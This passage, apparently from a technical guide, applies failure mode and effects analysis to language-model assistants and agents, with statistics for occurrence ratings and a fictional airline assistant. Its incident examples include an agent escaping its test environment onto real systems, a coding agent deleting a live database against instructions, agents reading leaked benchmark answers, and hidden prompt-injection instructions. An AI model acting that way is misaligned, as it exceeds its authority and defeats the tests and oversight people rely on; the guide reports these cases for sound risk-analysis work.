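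Each part would pass its own test, but nobody had assigned any part the function of confirming that a procedure is still in force. A worksheet that lists only the parts would therefore miss the failure, while one that starts from the functions of the whole system could include the mode "presents a superseded procedure as current". A tester can check for this mode with little effort by replacing a procedure, leaving the old one in the store, and asking the assistant about it. A control could be equally simple, such as comparing the revision number with a register of valid procedures before showing the answer.

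### The twelve failure modes

The table below gives five of the twelve modes with their causes, signals and controls, slightly reworded.

| Failure mode | Level | Typical causes | Detection signals | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | 1 | New users, sensors, policies or document collections | Inputs shift away from earlier ones; errors on fixed test cases; results worsen while inputs stay stable | Drift monitoring; targeted re-evaluation; cautious routing of requests |
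| Tool or environment failure | 1–2 | Timeouts; changed interfaces; tools that respond inconsistently | More tool errors; longer runs | Health monitoring; automatic cut-offs; robust connections to tools |
| Poisoned or "zombie" memory | 2 | The store accepts items passively; nothing expires; nothing resolves conflicts | Reuse of stale items; unsupported claims that keep returning | Filters on what enters memory; expiry; a veto on contradictions; records of deletions |
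| Unsafe actions | 2–3 | Ambiguous procedure; excess permissions; mistaken target; no way to undo | Actions outside the task; access to credentials; attempted destructive commands | Minimum permissions; an independent gate; confirmation; rollback |
| Multi-agent information loss | 4 | Summaries; free-form messages | Quality falls with each handoff; critical facts go missing | Structured messages; excerpts from the source; fewer handoffs |

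Four of the remaining modes concern the model's answers. A brittle system gives a very different result when a user rephrases a request. Fixed input formats and safe fallbacks help with this. A miscalibrated system is confident when wrong, so it should abstain or pass doubtful cases to a person. Hallucination shows up as missing citations or contradictions with a source, which provenance checks can catch. Unsound reasoning includes invented premises and forgotten constraints, and contradictions between repeated runs are one sign of it.

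The last three failure modes concern the agent's surroundings. Groups of agents can defer to a dominant member or reach deadlock. Pan and colleagues suggest arbitration and recording dissent. "Agent traps" are hostile content placed where an agent will read it, and the controls include isolating the agent and checking the content's source. In a containment failure, an agent under test reaches real systems. Traffic across the test boundary is a sign of this failure, and limiting the agent's connections to a list of permitted destinations is a control.

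The signals are the most useful part of the table because a team can log most of them. But a team should lower the detection rating (D) only for signals that arrive in time for someone or something to intervene. For example, a gate can block an attempted destructive command before it takes effect, but longer runs become apparent only after the agent has acted, perhaps many times.

Pan and colleagues sensibly count a justified refusal to answer as a success. They also count a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning behind it is invalid. That rule is hard to apply, since they warn that a model's written reasoning may not be what produced its answer. A reviewer who finds a flaw in the reasoning can't be sure that it affected the answer. Unless the user relies on the reasoning itself, it seems better to list bad reasoning as a cause and the wrong answer or action as the failure mode.

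### What is missing from the worksheet

The AI-FMEA table has no ratings for S, O or D. It also has no column for the function or the effect, and severity can't be rated without an effect. For example, "unsafe actions" could mean deleting a draft or deleting a company's customer records. A team would need to split that line before rating it, just as the Bern team would have needed to split "faulty model prediction".

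*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) rates the severity of a list of agent failures, though it describes the ratings as illustrative judgements. It bases them on four criteria: how widely the harm could spread, whether anyone can reverse it, how much autonomy the agent had, and how easily someone could detect the problem before harm occurred. The first two suit an S rating. Reversibility matters more for agents than for text, because a person can ignore a bad paragraph but may be unable to recover a deleted database. Detectability belongs only in the D rating, like the pharmacist's check in the section on medication reviews.

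The mode column also mixes causes with behaviour. Drift is a change in the inputs or the world, which causes outdated answers, while "unsafe actions" describes what the agent does. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) avoids this by using separate taxonomies for fault types, symptoms and root causes. This separation is close to what a worksheet needs. It also lets analysts trace a fault from one component to another, which is useful because the study found that failures in agent systems rarely stay within one component.

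At least half of the twelve modes span more than one level, so a team could easily count one event more than once. Pan and colleagues give an example from cybersecurity testing that involves all four levels. An agent finds a route out of its test environment (level 1), continues past the intended boundary (level 2), affects real systems without authority (level 3), and exposes weak oversight of the test (level 4). They present the levels as complementary views of an incident, which is reasonable for an investigation. But if each level has its own line on the worksheet, this one event adds four failures to the occurrence counts, and all four lines may receive the same high S.

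Overlap of this kind is common. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collected 487 public reports of incidents and vulnerabilities involving AI agents and assigned codes from a security list of ten agent risks. The 451 reports within the scope of that list received 964 codes, an average of 2.14 each, so counting each code as a separate event would more than double the number of events. The registry stores the dominant code first, which suggests that an FMEA should count each event once, under its main failure mode, and record the other levels as causes or failed controls.

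### Two other lists

*Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) lists fifteen failure modes in three groups of five, according to where they arise. Reasoning failures arise inside the model, input and context failures arise before it generates anything, and system and operational failures arise afterwards. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) covers only groups of agents that a single organisation controls, and lists six failure modes.

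| List | Sorted by | Examples of causes listed as modes | Example of overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, 12 modes | Level of the system | Drift; agent traps | Hallucination and unsound reasoning can both involve invented facts |
| Vinay, 15 modes | Place in the processing chain | Ambiguous prompts; hostile instructions; failure of an outside tool | Lost context can look like failure to follow instructions |
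| Reid and colleagues, 6 modes | Type of interaction | Use of similar models; poor grasp of what other agents know | Similar models and conformity can both produce a false consensus |

Vinay's five input and context failures are really causes. For example, if a long conversation pushes an early instruction out of the text the model can read, the user sees the assistant ignore it. That looks the same as "failure to follow task constraints", which is in another group. A reviewer would need the logs as well as the output to tell them apart.

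Vinay is better at explaining how neighbouring modes differ. A model that contradicts its own earlier statement need not have invented a fact, and an agent that loops may never contradict itself but also never finishes. Reviewers need distinctions like these. The list also includes two useful entries that the AI-FMEA lacks. One is output that is valid in form but breaks a business rule, such as a correctly formatted refund above the permitted limit. The other is a loss of accuracy after an organisation cuts costs, for instance by switching to a weaker model. This second entry is a cause, but an easy one to forget, because it triggers no alert. (Vinay's abstract also mentions version drift, which is not among the fifteen.)

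Reid and colleagues define a failure mode as the mechanism through which a system can fail, so their modes are also closer to causes. Their examples are still easy to turn into worksheet entries. In one, an agent that manages the grid reports after a power cut that a substation is "stable", meaning that it is out of immediate danger but cannot yet carry a full load. An agent that writes public announcements takes this to mean "repaired" and tells residents to use power normally. The surge in demand causes a second blackout. The mode is "announces that power is back to normal when it is not", the cause is the ambiguous word "stable", and the effect is the second blackout.

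Another example from Reid and colleagues shows how a small error can grow. A forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K". The purchasing agent orders materials for 105,000 units, the planning agent books overtime and the logistics agent reserves trucks. Reid and colleagues suggest planting this error in a simulation, adding up the cost, and timing how long a manager takes to trace it back to the chart. The cost would inform the severity rating (S), and the time the detection rating (D). They leave the severity rating to each organisation because it depends on how the organisation uses the agents.

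Their categories overlap too. In one example, an agent orders a large stock of retro game consoles at the current price while another raises the price by 250%, and the consoles don't sell. Reid and colleagues attribute this to poor modelling of other agents, but it fits equally well under their category for agents that pursue conflicting objectives. An FMEA team can avoid choosing between the categories by recording the failure as "orders stock without accounting for a planned price change", then listing both explanations as possible causes and testing them.

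### What reported incidents can add

Incident reports can be used to check lists that experts draw up without them. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) builds a taxonomy from 9,705 news articles about AI incidents, not all of which involved language models. It classifies how organisations and authorities responded but does not measure whether the responses worked. A language model extracted the responses from 6,893 of the articles and sorted them under 32 labels. The new categories include withdrawing or restricting a system, legal action, financial measures such as compensation, and "Avoidance & Denial".

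This is of limited use for the failure mode column, but it can prompt a team to plan its response. An organisation that may have to withdraw a feature quickly should make sure in advance that it can. Most of the responses come after the harm, so they might limit the damage but would not make a failure rarer or easier to catch, and denial is not a control. The number of articles that mention a response is also a poor measure of its value, since it depends on what journalists cover.

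The registry is more helpful for finding missing modes. Kumar and colleagues record separately what role the AI system played, how the event became public, and whether anyone suffered real harm. In one case, a coding agent reportedly deleted a company's live database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. In another, researchers showed that a specially written email could make an office assistant leak data, but there was no documented harm to a customer. Both belong on a list of possible failures, but only the first is evidence of harm. Neither can be used to estimate a failure rate, because nobody knows how many tasks such agents complete without incident.

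Of the 487 records, 36 concern people who acted on an AI system's output, and 31 of those involve real harm. The AI-FMEA table has no line for this kind of failure, although the maintenance example depends on a technician who accepts a wrong answer. Pan and colleagues treat excessive trust in automation as a condition that makes other failures worse. A team could do the same, but it should then include the person's check of the output as a control and test how often that check catches errors.

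Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells security products for agents, which could influence what they collect. One person assigned or settled the original labels, and the second reviewer could see them, so there are no agreement figures. Even so, their findings count against a narrow focus on attacks, since 92 records had no attacker and 87 of these involved real harm. All 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a security test for agents, involve an attacker's instructions, so an agent could pass that test and still delete a database without an attacker's involvement.

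An attack fits best in the cause column. An agent that sends customer data to the wrong recipient may have misread the request, or it may have followed an instruction that an attacker hid in a document. The two causes can share a severity rating but need separate lines for occurrence and controls. Misreadings occur at a fairly stable rate, which a team can estimate from repeated tests. Attackers choose when to act and adapt to defences, so a test can only show how often an attack succeeds once someone tries it. The team needs a separate estimate of how often people will try. The AI-FMEA's memory mode needs the same treatment because it covers both deliberate tampering and items that have become outdated.

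### Why agents built on the same model fail together

Organisations often use one agent to check another. It is tempting to multiply their failure rates: if the first agent gets 10% of reports wrong and the checker misses 10% of errors, only 1% of reports should go out with an error. This is right only if the checker is as likely to miss the first agent's errors as any others. In general, for two agents A and B that each fail at some rate p:

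$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_A\,p_B + \mathrm{Cov}(F_A, F_B)$$

F is 1 when an agent fails and 0 when it succeeds. Multiplying the two failure rates leaves out the covariance, which is positive if the agents tend to fail on the same tasks.

Two copies of one model have the same training and so tend to make the same mistakes, even with different instructions. Reid and colleagues imagine five fraud-detection agents derived from one model. A new fraud scheme uses phrasing that the model misclassifies, so all five approve the transactions, and their agreement looks like strong evidence that the transactions are legitimate. Agents can also talk each other into an error. Hiding their answers from one another may help with that, but it won't help if they make the same mistake when they work separately.

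*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) measured the effect across 18,000 retail and financial tasks, such as applying refund rules or checking transaction limits. In each task, one agent handed over to a second, and ordinary code scored both agents. The first agent always used the same small model. The second used that model for 6,000 tasks, a different model from the same company for another 6,000, and a model from another company for the remaining 6,000.

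| Model of the second agent | First fails | Second fails | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 39.4% | 37.2% | 14.6% | 36.3% |
| Different model, same company | 39.3% | 50.8% | 19.9% | 38.2% |
| Different company | 37.9% | 36.9% | 14.0% | 33.1% |

When both agents used the same model, they failed together two and a half times as often as multiplying their separate failure rates would predict. Some of this could come from the handoff, since a bad result from the first agent makes the second agent's task harder. But Bhardwaj and colleagues found a similar pattern in smaller experiments where the agents never saw each other's work.

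Using a different model helped less than one might hope. When the first agent failed, the odds of the second failing were about 784 times as high as when the first succeeded. With a model from another company, the ratio was still about 107. Choosing a model from another company rather than another model from the same company made no consistent difference.

Other studies find shared errors across models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), pairs of models often gave the same wrong answer, and more accurate models did so more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

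Part of the explanation may be that some tasks are hard for every model. If 35% of tasks were too hard for both agents and each agent failed independently on 3% of the rest, each would fail about 37% of all tasks and both would fail about 35%. These rates are close to the results above, and they don't require any special similarity between the models. Then a different kind of check would help more than a different model. For example, ordinary code can verify a refund limit, as it did when Bhardwaj and colleagues scored their tasks.

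Multiplying the agents' failure rates makes a system look safer than it is when one agent backs up or checks another, while multiplying their success rates makes a chain look worse than it is when every agent has to succeed. With the same model in both roles, the product of the success rates was 38.1%, but both agents succeeded on 59.7% of tasks.

A team that wants to use one agent to check another should therefore test the two as a pair. It can give the checker the first agent's real errors and base D on the share the checker misses. Errors that the team invents may be easier to find, because they need not fall in the blind spots the two agents share. In the same-model experiment, the second agent failed on 37% of all tasks but on 92% of those where the first had failed. The second agent was doing its own task rather than checking the first agent's work, so 92% is not an estimate of how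 many errors a checker would miss, but it shows how misleading an overall failure rate can be.

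## From repeated outputs to an occurrence rating

To turn a count of test failures into an occurrence rating (O), a team has to decide what to divide the count by, allow for chance, correct for judging errors, and adjust for the difference between test questions and real ones. Any of these steps can change O by several points.

### Choosing the unit

The doctors in the CREOLA study found 84 major hallucinations in 12,999 sentences from 450 notes, which is 0.65% of sentences, or 0.19 per note. On the likelihood scale that Asgari and colleagues published, the per-sentence rate is "very low" (under 1%) and the per-note rate is "medium" (10–60%). For an error with a Major consequence, their matrix gives a risk level of 2 at the per-sentence rate and 3 at the per-note rate, so the software meets the NHS target of 2 only if errors are counted per sentence.

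Their scale refers to errors per 25 notes, so the rating should use the figure per note. That figure, 0.19, is an average number of errors, so a note with three errors counts three times. The share of notes with at least one major hallucination can't exceed 18.7%, and it would be about 17% if the errors were spread randomly across the notes. If they all fell in fewer than 45 notes, the share would be below 10% and the rating would drop to "low". Some clustering is likely, since 25 of the 84 errors came from the 25 notes of a single experiment.

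The best unit for an occurrence rate is usually the demand, meaning one request for the system to do its job. For a medical scribe that is a note, because the doctor signs the whole note and the patient bears the consequences of its contents. A rate per sentence would also make padding look like an improvement, since writing twice as many sentences with the same mistakes would halve the rate. For agents, Pan and colleagues suggest task-hours or tool calls as possible measures of exposure. Tool calls suit a failure such as deleting the wrong file, which can happen at any call, but "does not report a mismatch" is a failure of the whole task.

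A team has to count the same way throughout, whatever unit it uses. Allaf and Ozcan counted each type of error at most once per response, so an answer with ten untraceable citations counted the same as an answer with one. This method works for calculating a rate per response, but not for estimating how many such citations a reader will encounter.

### What a clean test can show

Suppose a system fails on a share p of demands. The chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

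$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. A team that runs 3,000 trials without a failure can therefore claim only that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

| Claim about the failure rate | Trials needed, all without failure |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 |
| Below 1% | 299 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 |
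| Below 0.01% | 29,956 |

The last row is what the radiotherapy scale in the Bern analysis requires for an O of 1. Hardly any team will have 30,000 expert-checked outputs, so an O of 1 for a language model usually rests on hope. One failure also makes the claim much more expensive. To support "below 0.1%" with a single failure, a test needs about 4,700 trials. (These are one-sided bounds. A two-sided 95% interval replaces the 3 with 3.7, which gives the 1.8% quoted earlier for the NHS medication reviewer's possible misses.)

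When a test does produce failures, the team needs an interval around the observed rate p̂. A common choice, which Allaf and Ozcan also use, is the Wilson interval:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

CREOLA's Experiment 8, one of its two best, had one major hallucination in 25 notes. The observed rate is 4%, but the confidence interval runs from 0.7% to 20% and overlaps three of the five likelihood classes. Experiment 11 had no major omissions, but the one-sided upper bound on its major omission rate is still 11%. A sample of 25 notes can reveal a bad prompt, but it is far too small to support an occurrence rating.

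If the interval covers several ratings, the team can test more or choose the highest of them. The highest seems right when the effect is severe, since rating a dangerous failure too low is worse than doing some unnecessary work. Choosing it also gives the team a reason to collect more data, because a longer test with no failures would lower O.

### Different prompts and repeated runs

The bounds above assume independent trials, and with a language model, what a team repeats matters a lot. For example, two systems might both fail 2% of the time.

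| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| How it fails | Every prompt fails on 2% of runs | 2% of prompts fail on every run |
| Average failure rate | 2% | 2% |
| Chance that a given prompt fails at least once in ten runs | 18% | 2% |

The 18% is 1 − 0.98¹⁰. An employee who uses system A every day will eventually get a wrong answer to a question the system has answered correctly many times. Asking again usually helps, and software that compares two answers to the same question would catch most of the failures. With system B, everyone who asks one of the bad questions gets the same wrong answer, so comparing two runs catches nothing. The two systems have the same O but should get different detection ratings. System B is easier to repair, though, because a tester who finds a bad question can reproduce the failure at will.

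Real systems fall in between. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) traces the variation in a model's output to four sources: the input, the model's parameters, the probabilities it assigns to the next piece of text, and the procedure that picks from them. A team that rents one fixed version of a model can't vary the parameters, but it can reword or otherwise change the input, and it can run the same input again. A paraphrase can shift the probabilities enough to change the answer, even if the model and the picking procedure stay the same.

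The correlation ρ between two runs of the same prompt measures where a system lies between the two extremes. It is 0 for system A and 1 for system B. If a team runs each prompt m times, the variance of its estimated failure rate is larger than for the same number of independent trials by a factor called the design effect:

$$D_{\text{eff}} = 1 + (m-1)\rho, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{D_{\text{eff}}}$$

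Here n is the total number of runs and n_eff is the number of independent trials that would be equally informative. The table shows four ways to allocate 1,000 runs when ρ is 0.5.

| Prompts | Runs of each | Design effect | Equivalent independent trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 200 | 5 | 3 | 333 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.5 | 182 |
| 10 | 100 | 50.5 | 20 |

To rate occurrence, a team should therefore use as many different prompts as it can and run most of them once. It needs to repeat a smaller set to estimate ρ and find out which kind of failure it has.

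The orthodontic audit collected five responses per question, so m is 5. For clinical errors, ρ was 0.83, which gives a design effect of 4.32, so the 500 responses carry about as much information as 116 independent ones. For hallucinations of any kind, ρ was only 0.07, and the same responses are equivalent to about 391 independent ones. Allaf and Ozcan report a clinical error rate of 13.0% with an interval of 10.3–16.2%, and they note that the interval ignores clustering and applies only to their own set of questions. An effective sample size of 116 instead of 500 would widen it to about 8–20%.

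This calculation is an illustration, not a measurement, for two reasons. The audit asked five different models each question once, so the 0.83 describes how much models fail on the same questions, not how much one model repeats itself. The 0.83 also comes from a statistical model that estimates correlation on an underlying scale, where it is usually higher than the correlation between observed failures, so the 116 is probably somewhat too low.

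### How consistent are agents?

For repeated runs of the same system, better evidence comes from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, in which Rabanser and colleagues gave 15 models the same tasks five times each. One set consists of 165 questions that require web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning (GAIA). The other has 26 airline customer-service tasks, in which the agent changes bookings or issues refunds in a simulated database (τ-bench). They score consistency from the share p̂ₜ of successful runs on each task t, averaged over T tasks:

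$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat p_t - 1)^2$$

A task scores 1 for consistency if all five attempts succeed or all five fail. A task that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds three times scores 0.04. One of the paper's examples is an airline agent that approves a customer's refund request on three attempts and refuses the identical request on two.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the group's online results page, lists consistency scores from 0.55 to 0.87. With five runs per task, a score of C means that two runs of the same task end differently in (5/8)(1 − C) of cases. That is about 8% for the most consistent agent, which succeeded on 79.0% of runs, and about 28% for the least consistent, which succeeded on 50.3%.

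From the same figures, we can roughly estimate ρ by comparing the variation within tasks with the total variation implied by each agent's success rate. The estimates range from about 0.44 to 0.76 across the 15 agents. At those values, five runs of one task give only as much information about an agent's average success rate as 1.2 to 1.8 runs of different tasks, so repeats are a poor way to estimate it for agents too. But ρ is also well below 1, so a single run of each task can't show which tasks an agent completes reliably.

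Rabanser and colleagues found this variation even though they set the temperature to zero wherever the supplier allowed it, which removes the deliberate randomness in choosing text. They attribute the remaining variation to causes such as rounding errors and the load on the supplier's servers. They also warn that agents may look more consistent at zero than they would at the higher temperatures some tasks need. A team therefore can't assume that one test of each prompt is enough, even at a low temperature.

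A high consistency score does not by itself indicate quality. According to Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page, this older model completed only 20.5% of the airline runs but had a consistency of 0.76, because it failed many tasks every time. The score is also unsuitable for rare failure modes. If every prompt produced an invented policy on 1% of runs, C would be 0.96, even though the failures would be completely unpredictable. For such a mode, a team should estimate ρ instead.

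Two other measures used for agents, pass@k and pass^k, show why consistency matters for the effect of a failure. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. An agent with an independent 90% chance of success on each run has a pass@5 of 99.999% and a pass^5 of 59%. Pass@5 is the relevant measure for a programmer who can test five suggestions and keep the best, while an airline that has to treat five customers alike needs pass^5. Princeton reports a substantial gap between the two measures for all the models.

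Newer models are more accurate but not much more consistent. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both from April 2026, were no more reliable overall than their predecessors on the open-ended questions, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones. The final version of the study is the better source for consistency figures, because the preprint's formula mistakenly gave every task a score of zero unless all five runs agreed.

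### Correcting for an imperfect judge

Someone has to decide whether each output is a failure, and for thousands of outputs this is often another language model. The judge's sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of sound outputs that it passes. If π is the true failure rate, the share of outputs it flags is:

$$\text{flagged rate} = \text{sensitivity} \times \pi + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \pi)$$

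Solving for π gives the correction:

$$\pi = \frac{\text{flagged rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Suppose a judge flags 3% of outputs and has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98. The true failure rate is then (0.03 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02), or about 1.3%. Of 1,000 outputs, about 13 are failures, and the judge flags ten of them. It also flags about 20 of the 987 sound outputs, so two in three flags are false alarms. This happens even though the judge is good by most standards, because sound outputs far outnumber failures.

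The correction depends heavily on the specificity. If it were 0.99, the estimated true rate would be 2.5%, and if it were 0.97, the estimate would be zero. A specificity below 0.97 would produce a negative rate, a sign that the specificity is wrong or that the test can't distinguish the failures from noise. To estimate a specificity of 0.98 to within one percentage point, a team needs experts to check about 750 sound outputs. The remaining uncertainty belongs in the interval around O.

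For rare failures, it is usually better to have people check every output the judge flagged, plus a random sample of those it passed. These checks show how many flags are correct and what the judge misses. For numerical claims, Allaf and Ozcan checked only the responses their software had flagged, so the audit does not show how many wrong values the software missed.

The formula applies to a yes-or-no judgement on each output. The judge in *CliniCIRCA* counted the errors in each summary, so it would first have to classify each summary as containing a given failure mode or not.

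An answer key can be wrong as well. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong solutions or ambiguous instructions. The agents' measured accuracy rose markedly when those 24 were excluded. A team that had taken O from the full set would have counted some correct work as failures. Errors can also favour the agent. In an earlier version of the GAIA test, the agents could open a file that contained the answers, and some found copies of the questions and solutions online.

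### Weighting by real use

Test sets usually contain a larger share of difficult questions than real use does, because testers want to find failures. In the orthodontic audit, clinical errors appeared in 60 of the 225 responses to questions with a false premise (26.7%) and in 5 of the 275 responses to the other questions (1.8%). The overall rate of 13.0% comes from a test set in which nearly half of the questions had a false premise, and Allaf and Ozcan warn against reading it as the rate in ordinary use.

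To estimate that rate, a team multiplies the failure rate pᵢ for each type of question by the share wᵢ of real questions of that type:

$$p = \sum_i w_i\,p_i$$

If 5% of orthodontists' questions had a false premise, the rate would be 0.05 × 26.7% + 0.95 × 1.8%, or about 3%. If 1% did, it would be about 2%. The team has to get these shares from real use, for example by sorting a random sample of past conversations by type. Before release, no such conversations exist, so the team has to guess the shares and should try a few guesses to see whether O changes.

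The wording of prompts also affects the failure rate. Rabanser and colleagues had a model rewrite each task in the style of a hurried user, with typing errors, abbreviations and fragments. Accuracy fell to between 76% and 96% of its original level, depending on the agent. An agent that completes 80% of neatly written tasks and keeps 90% of that accuracy would fail on 28% of the rewritten tasks, rather than 20%. Testers who write all the prompts themselves in full sentences are likely to rate O too low.

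Every line of the worksheet should also give its rate in the same unit, such as the percentage of all notes. A wrong dose can appear only in a note that mentions a medicine. If 30% of all notes mention a medicine and 4% of those contain a wrong dose, the rate is 1.2% of all notes. Without this conversion, a failure that arises only in unusual situations may rank above one that can arise in any note.

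### Failures per day and incident reports

A rate per demand does not show how many people a failure will affect. At one wrong note in 1,000, a surgery that writes 100 notes a day has a wrong one every ten days, while a supplier whose software drafts 50,000 notes a day has 50 every day. Some occurrence scales use frequencies per demand and others use frequencies over time, so the same system can get a low O on one and the maximum on the other. Rating O per demand, with the number of demands written beside it, is clearest. If usage grows tenfold, the team updates only that number and can see that more people will be harmed.

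The daily average can hide days with many failures. If failures depend on the question, as in system B, and a news story prompts hundreds of people to ask a question the system gets wrong, those failures will all fall on the same day. Pan and colleagues note that field records of AI failures often vary more than simple models of chance predict, and they recommend methods that account for this. This is a reason to plan for the worst day as well as the average one in the worksheet.

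Public incident reports, such as those in the registry of agent incidents, lack the number of demands. They are also incomplete, since people report only some of what goes wrong. A rate requires both missing figures:

$$\text{failure rate} = \frac{\text{reports}}{\text{demands} \times \text{share of failures that people report}}$$

A company knows how many conversations its assistant has had, but it may not know whether one customer in five complains about a wrong answer or one in 500, and the estimated failure rate differs by a factor of 100 between the two. A rise in reports may also mean only that more people use the system. Pan and colleagues therefore use incident reports to identify causes but not to calculate rates. They want registries to publish the number of systems in use and their task-hours or tool calls so that rates can be calculated.

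### Deliberate attacks

A fixed frequency is misleading for attacks because attackers choose when to act. A system can go a year without an incident because nobody has tried to attack it, then fail every day after somebody publishes a method. Rabanser and colleagues exclude deliberate attacks from their study, so a good consistency score is not evidence that a system resists attacks.

A more useful figure is the share of attack scenarios in which at least one of k attempts succeeds, for several values of k. The contrast between systems A and B also applies here, with a success rate of 1% per attempt.

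| Attempts | If every scenario gives way on 1% of attempts | If 1% of scenarios always give way |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |

One attempt per scenario isn't enough to distinguish these systems, though an attacker who kept trying for an afternoon would defeat the first in most scenarios. The team has to measure the curve because the later values can't be calculated from the first. Even the values in the left column may be too optimistic, since they apply to an attacker who learns nothing from failed attempts. Testers should therefore be free to change their approach after each refusal, as a real attacker would.

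The team can set k to the number of attempts its controls allow. If the software locks an account after ten suspicious requests, success within ten attempts is a reasonable basis for O, provided that attackers can't open new accounts. How many people will try is a separate judgement that depends on what they could gain. When the gain is large, as with refunds or customer data, it is safest to assume that someone will try and to rate O by the success rate alone. The worksheet should state this assumption so that nobody later lowers O because no attack has occurred yet.

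### When a rating expires

A measured rate applies only to the system configuration that was tested. Pan and colleagues advise teams to document every change to a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow and to retest whatever the change affects. Some systems also modify themselves, for example by storing what they have learned from earlier tasks. Pan and colleagues suggest treating each such lasting change as a new version too.

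The worksheet therefore has to record which model version O refers to, and that is not always possible. The orthodontic audit used a version of GPT-4o whose name included a date, which identifies the version tested, but it listed DeepSeek's model only as "deepseek-chat", which does not. If a supplier can replace the model behind such a name, a rating may become outdated without anyone in the organisation changing anything. Running a small fixed set of prompts every week would give some warning.

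Some changes don't require a full new test. Correcting a telephone number in one document is unlikely to affect how the system calculates refunds, but a new model can affect every line. A prompt change falls between the two, and its effects are easy to underestimate, as CREOLA's experiment with lists of facts showed.

Comparing two versions takes the fewest prompts when both receive the same ones and the comparison counts only those that exactly one version fails. If the versions are equally good, each should account for about half of these failures. Between the best and worst models in the orthodontic audit, six questions led to a clinical error in only one model, and it was the same model each time. If both models were equally likely to make each error, a split this uneven would occur about 3% of the time. However, this was the most extreme of ten comparisons, and it was not significant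 after Allaf and Ozcan corrected for that. They estimate that about 130 questions would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size, six percentage points.

A difference of six points would be a very large change for most failure modes. If a severe failure occurs in one answer in 200 and a new version doubles the rate, a test of 130 questions usually won't detect the increase. The team must then either run a much larger test or go back to the upper bound that its new data support. After 300 clean trials of the new version, that bound is 1%, even if the old version had passed 3,000 trials.

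## A complete worked analysis of an airline assistant

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are cheaper tickets for people travelling because of a death in the family. According to the chatbot, passengers who had already travelled could still apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but its answer linked to the airline's bereavement page, which ruled out applications after the trip. Moffatt bought two full-price flights and applied within a week, but did not get the reduction.

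In the small-claims decision *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told customers, and that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the website. The tribunal rejected both arguments, holding that the chatbot was part of the website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the website against another.

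The failure mode was that the chatbot stated a refund rule that was not in force, and the effect was that Moffatt paid for flights they would not otherwise have taken at that price. The link was a control that did not work. Moffatt also phoned the airline on the first day, and there is no evidence that the representative mentioned the rule. The cause is unknown because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and the chatbot may not have used a language model. Pan and colleagues still class the case as mainly a failure of a technical component.

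The rest of this section analyses a fictional airline's assistant, which uses a language model. It answers policy questions, looks up bookings and issues refunds of up to $200, and it has been in trial use for several months. Every number in the analysis is invented.

### From functions to failure modes

The assistant has three functions: to answer questions according to current policies, to grant valid refund requests and pay the right amount, and to show a booking only to the passenger who made it.

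The quick reference guide *FMEA* (Moore, Weber and colleagues, 1997) derives failure modes by negating each function. The item may not perform the function at all, or may perform it partly, intermittently or to excess. "Intermittently" is not much help here, since almost any failure of a language model can be intermittent. It is more useful to ask whether generated output could be absent, added, wrong, contradictory, misdirected or unauthorised.

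| Could the output be... | Policy answers | Refunds and bookings |
|---|---|---|
| Absent? | Leaves out a condition that changes the outcome | Refuses a valid request |
| Added? | Invents a refund policy | Pays the same refund twice |
| Wrong? | Quotes last year's rule | Pays the wrong amount |
| Contradictory? | Gives two different deadlines | Promises $150 and pays $100 |
| Misdirected? | Quotes the rule for another type of ticket | Reveals another passenger's booking |
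| Unauthorised? | Promises an exception that only staff can grant | Pays a refund that the policy does not allow |

Some of these entries describe the same kind of failure, and merging them leaves seven failure modes. Paying twice and paying less than promised are both wrong amounts. Last year's rule and the rule for another ticket are both real rules that do not apply to this passenger. An unauthorised promise is an invented policy. If an answer gives two deadlines, at least one is invented or does not apply.

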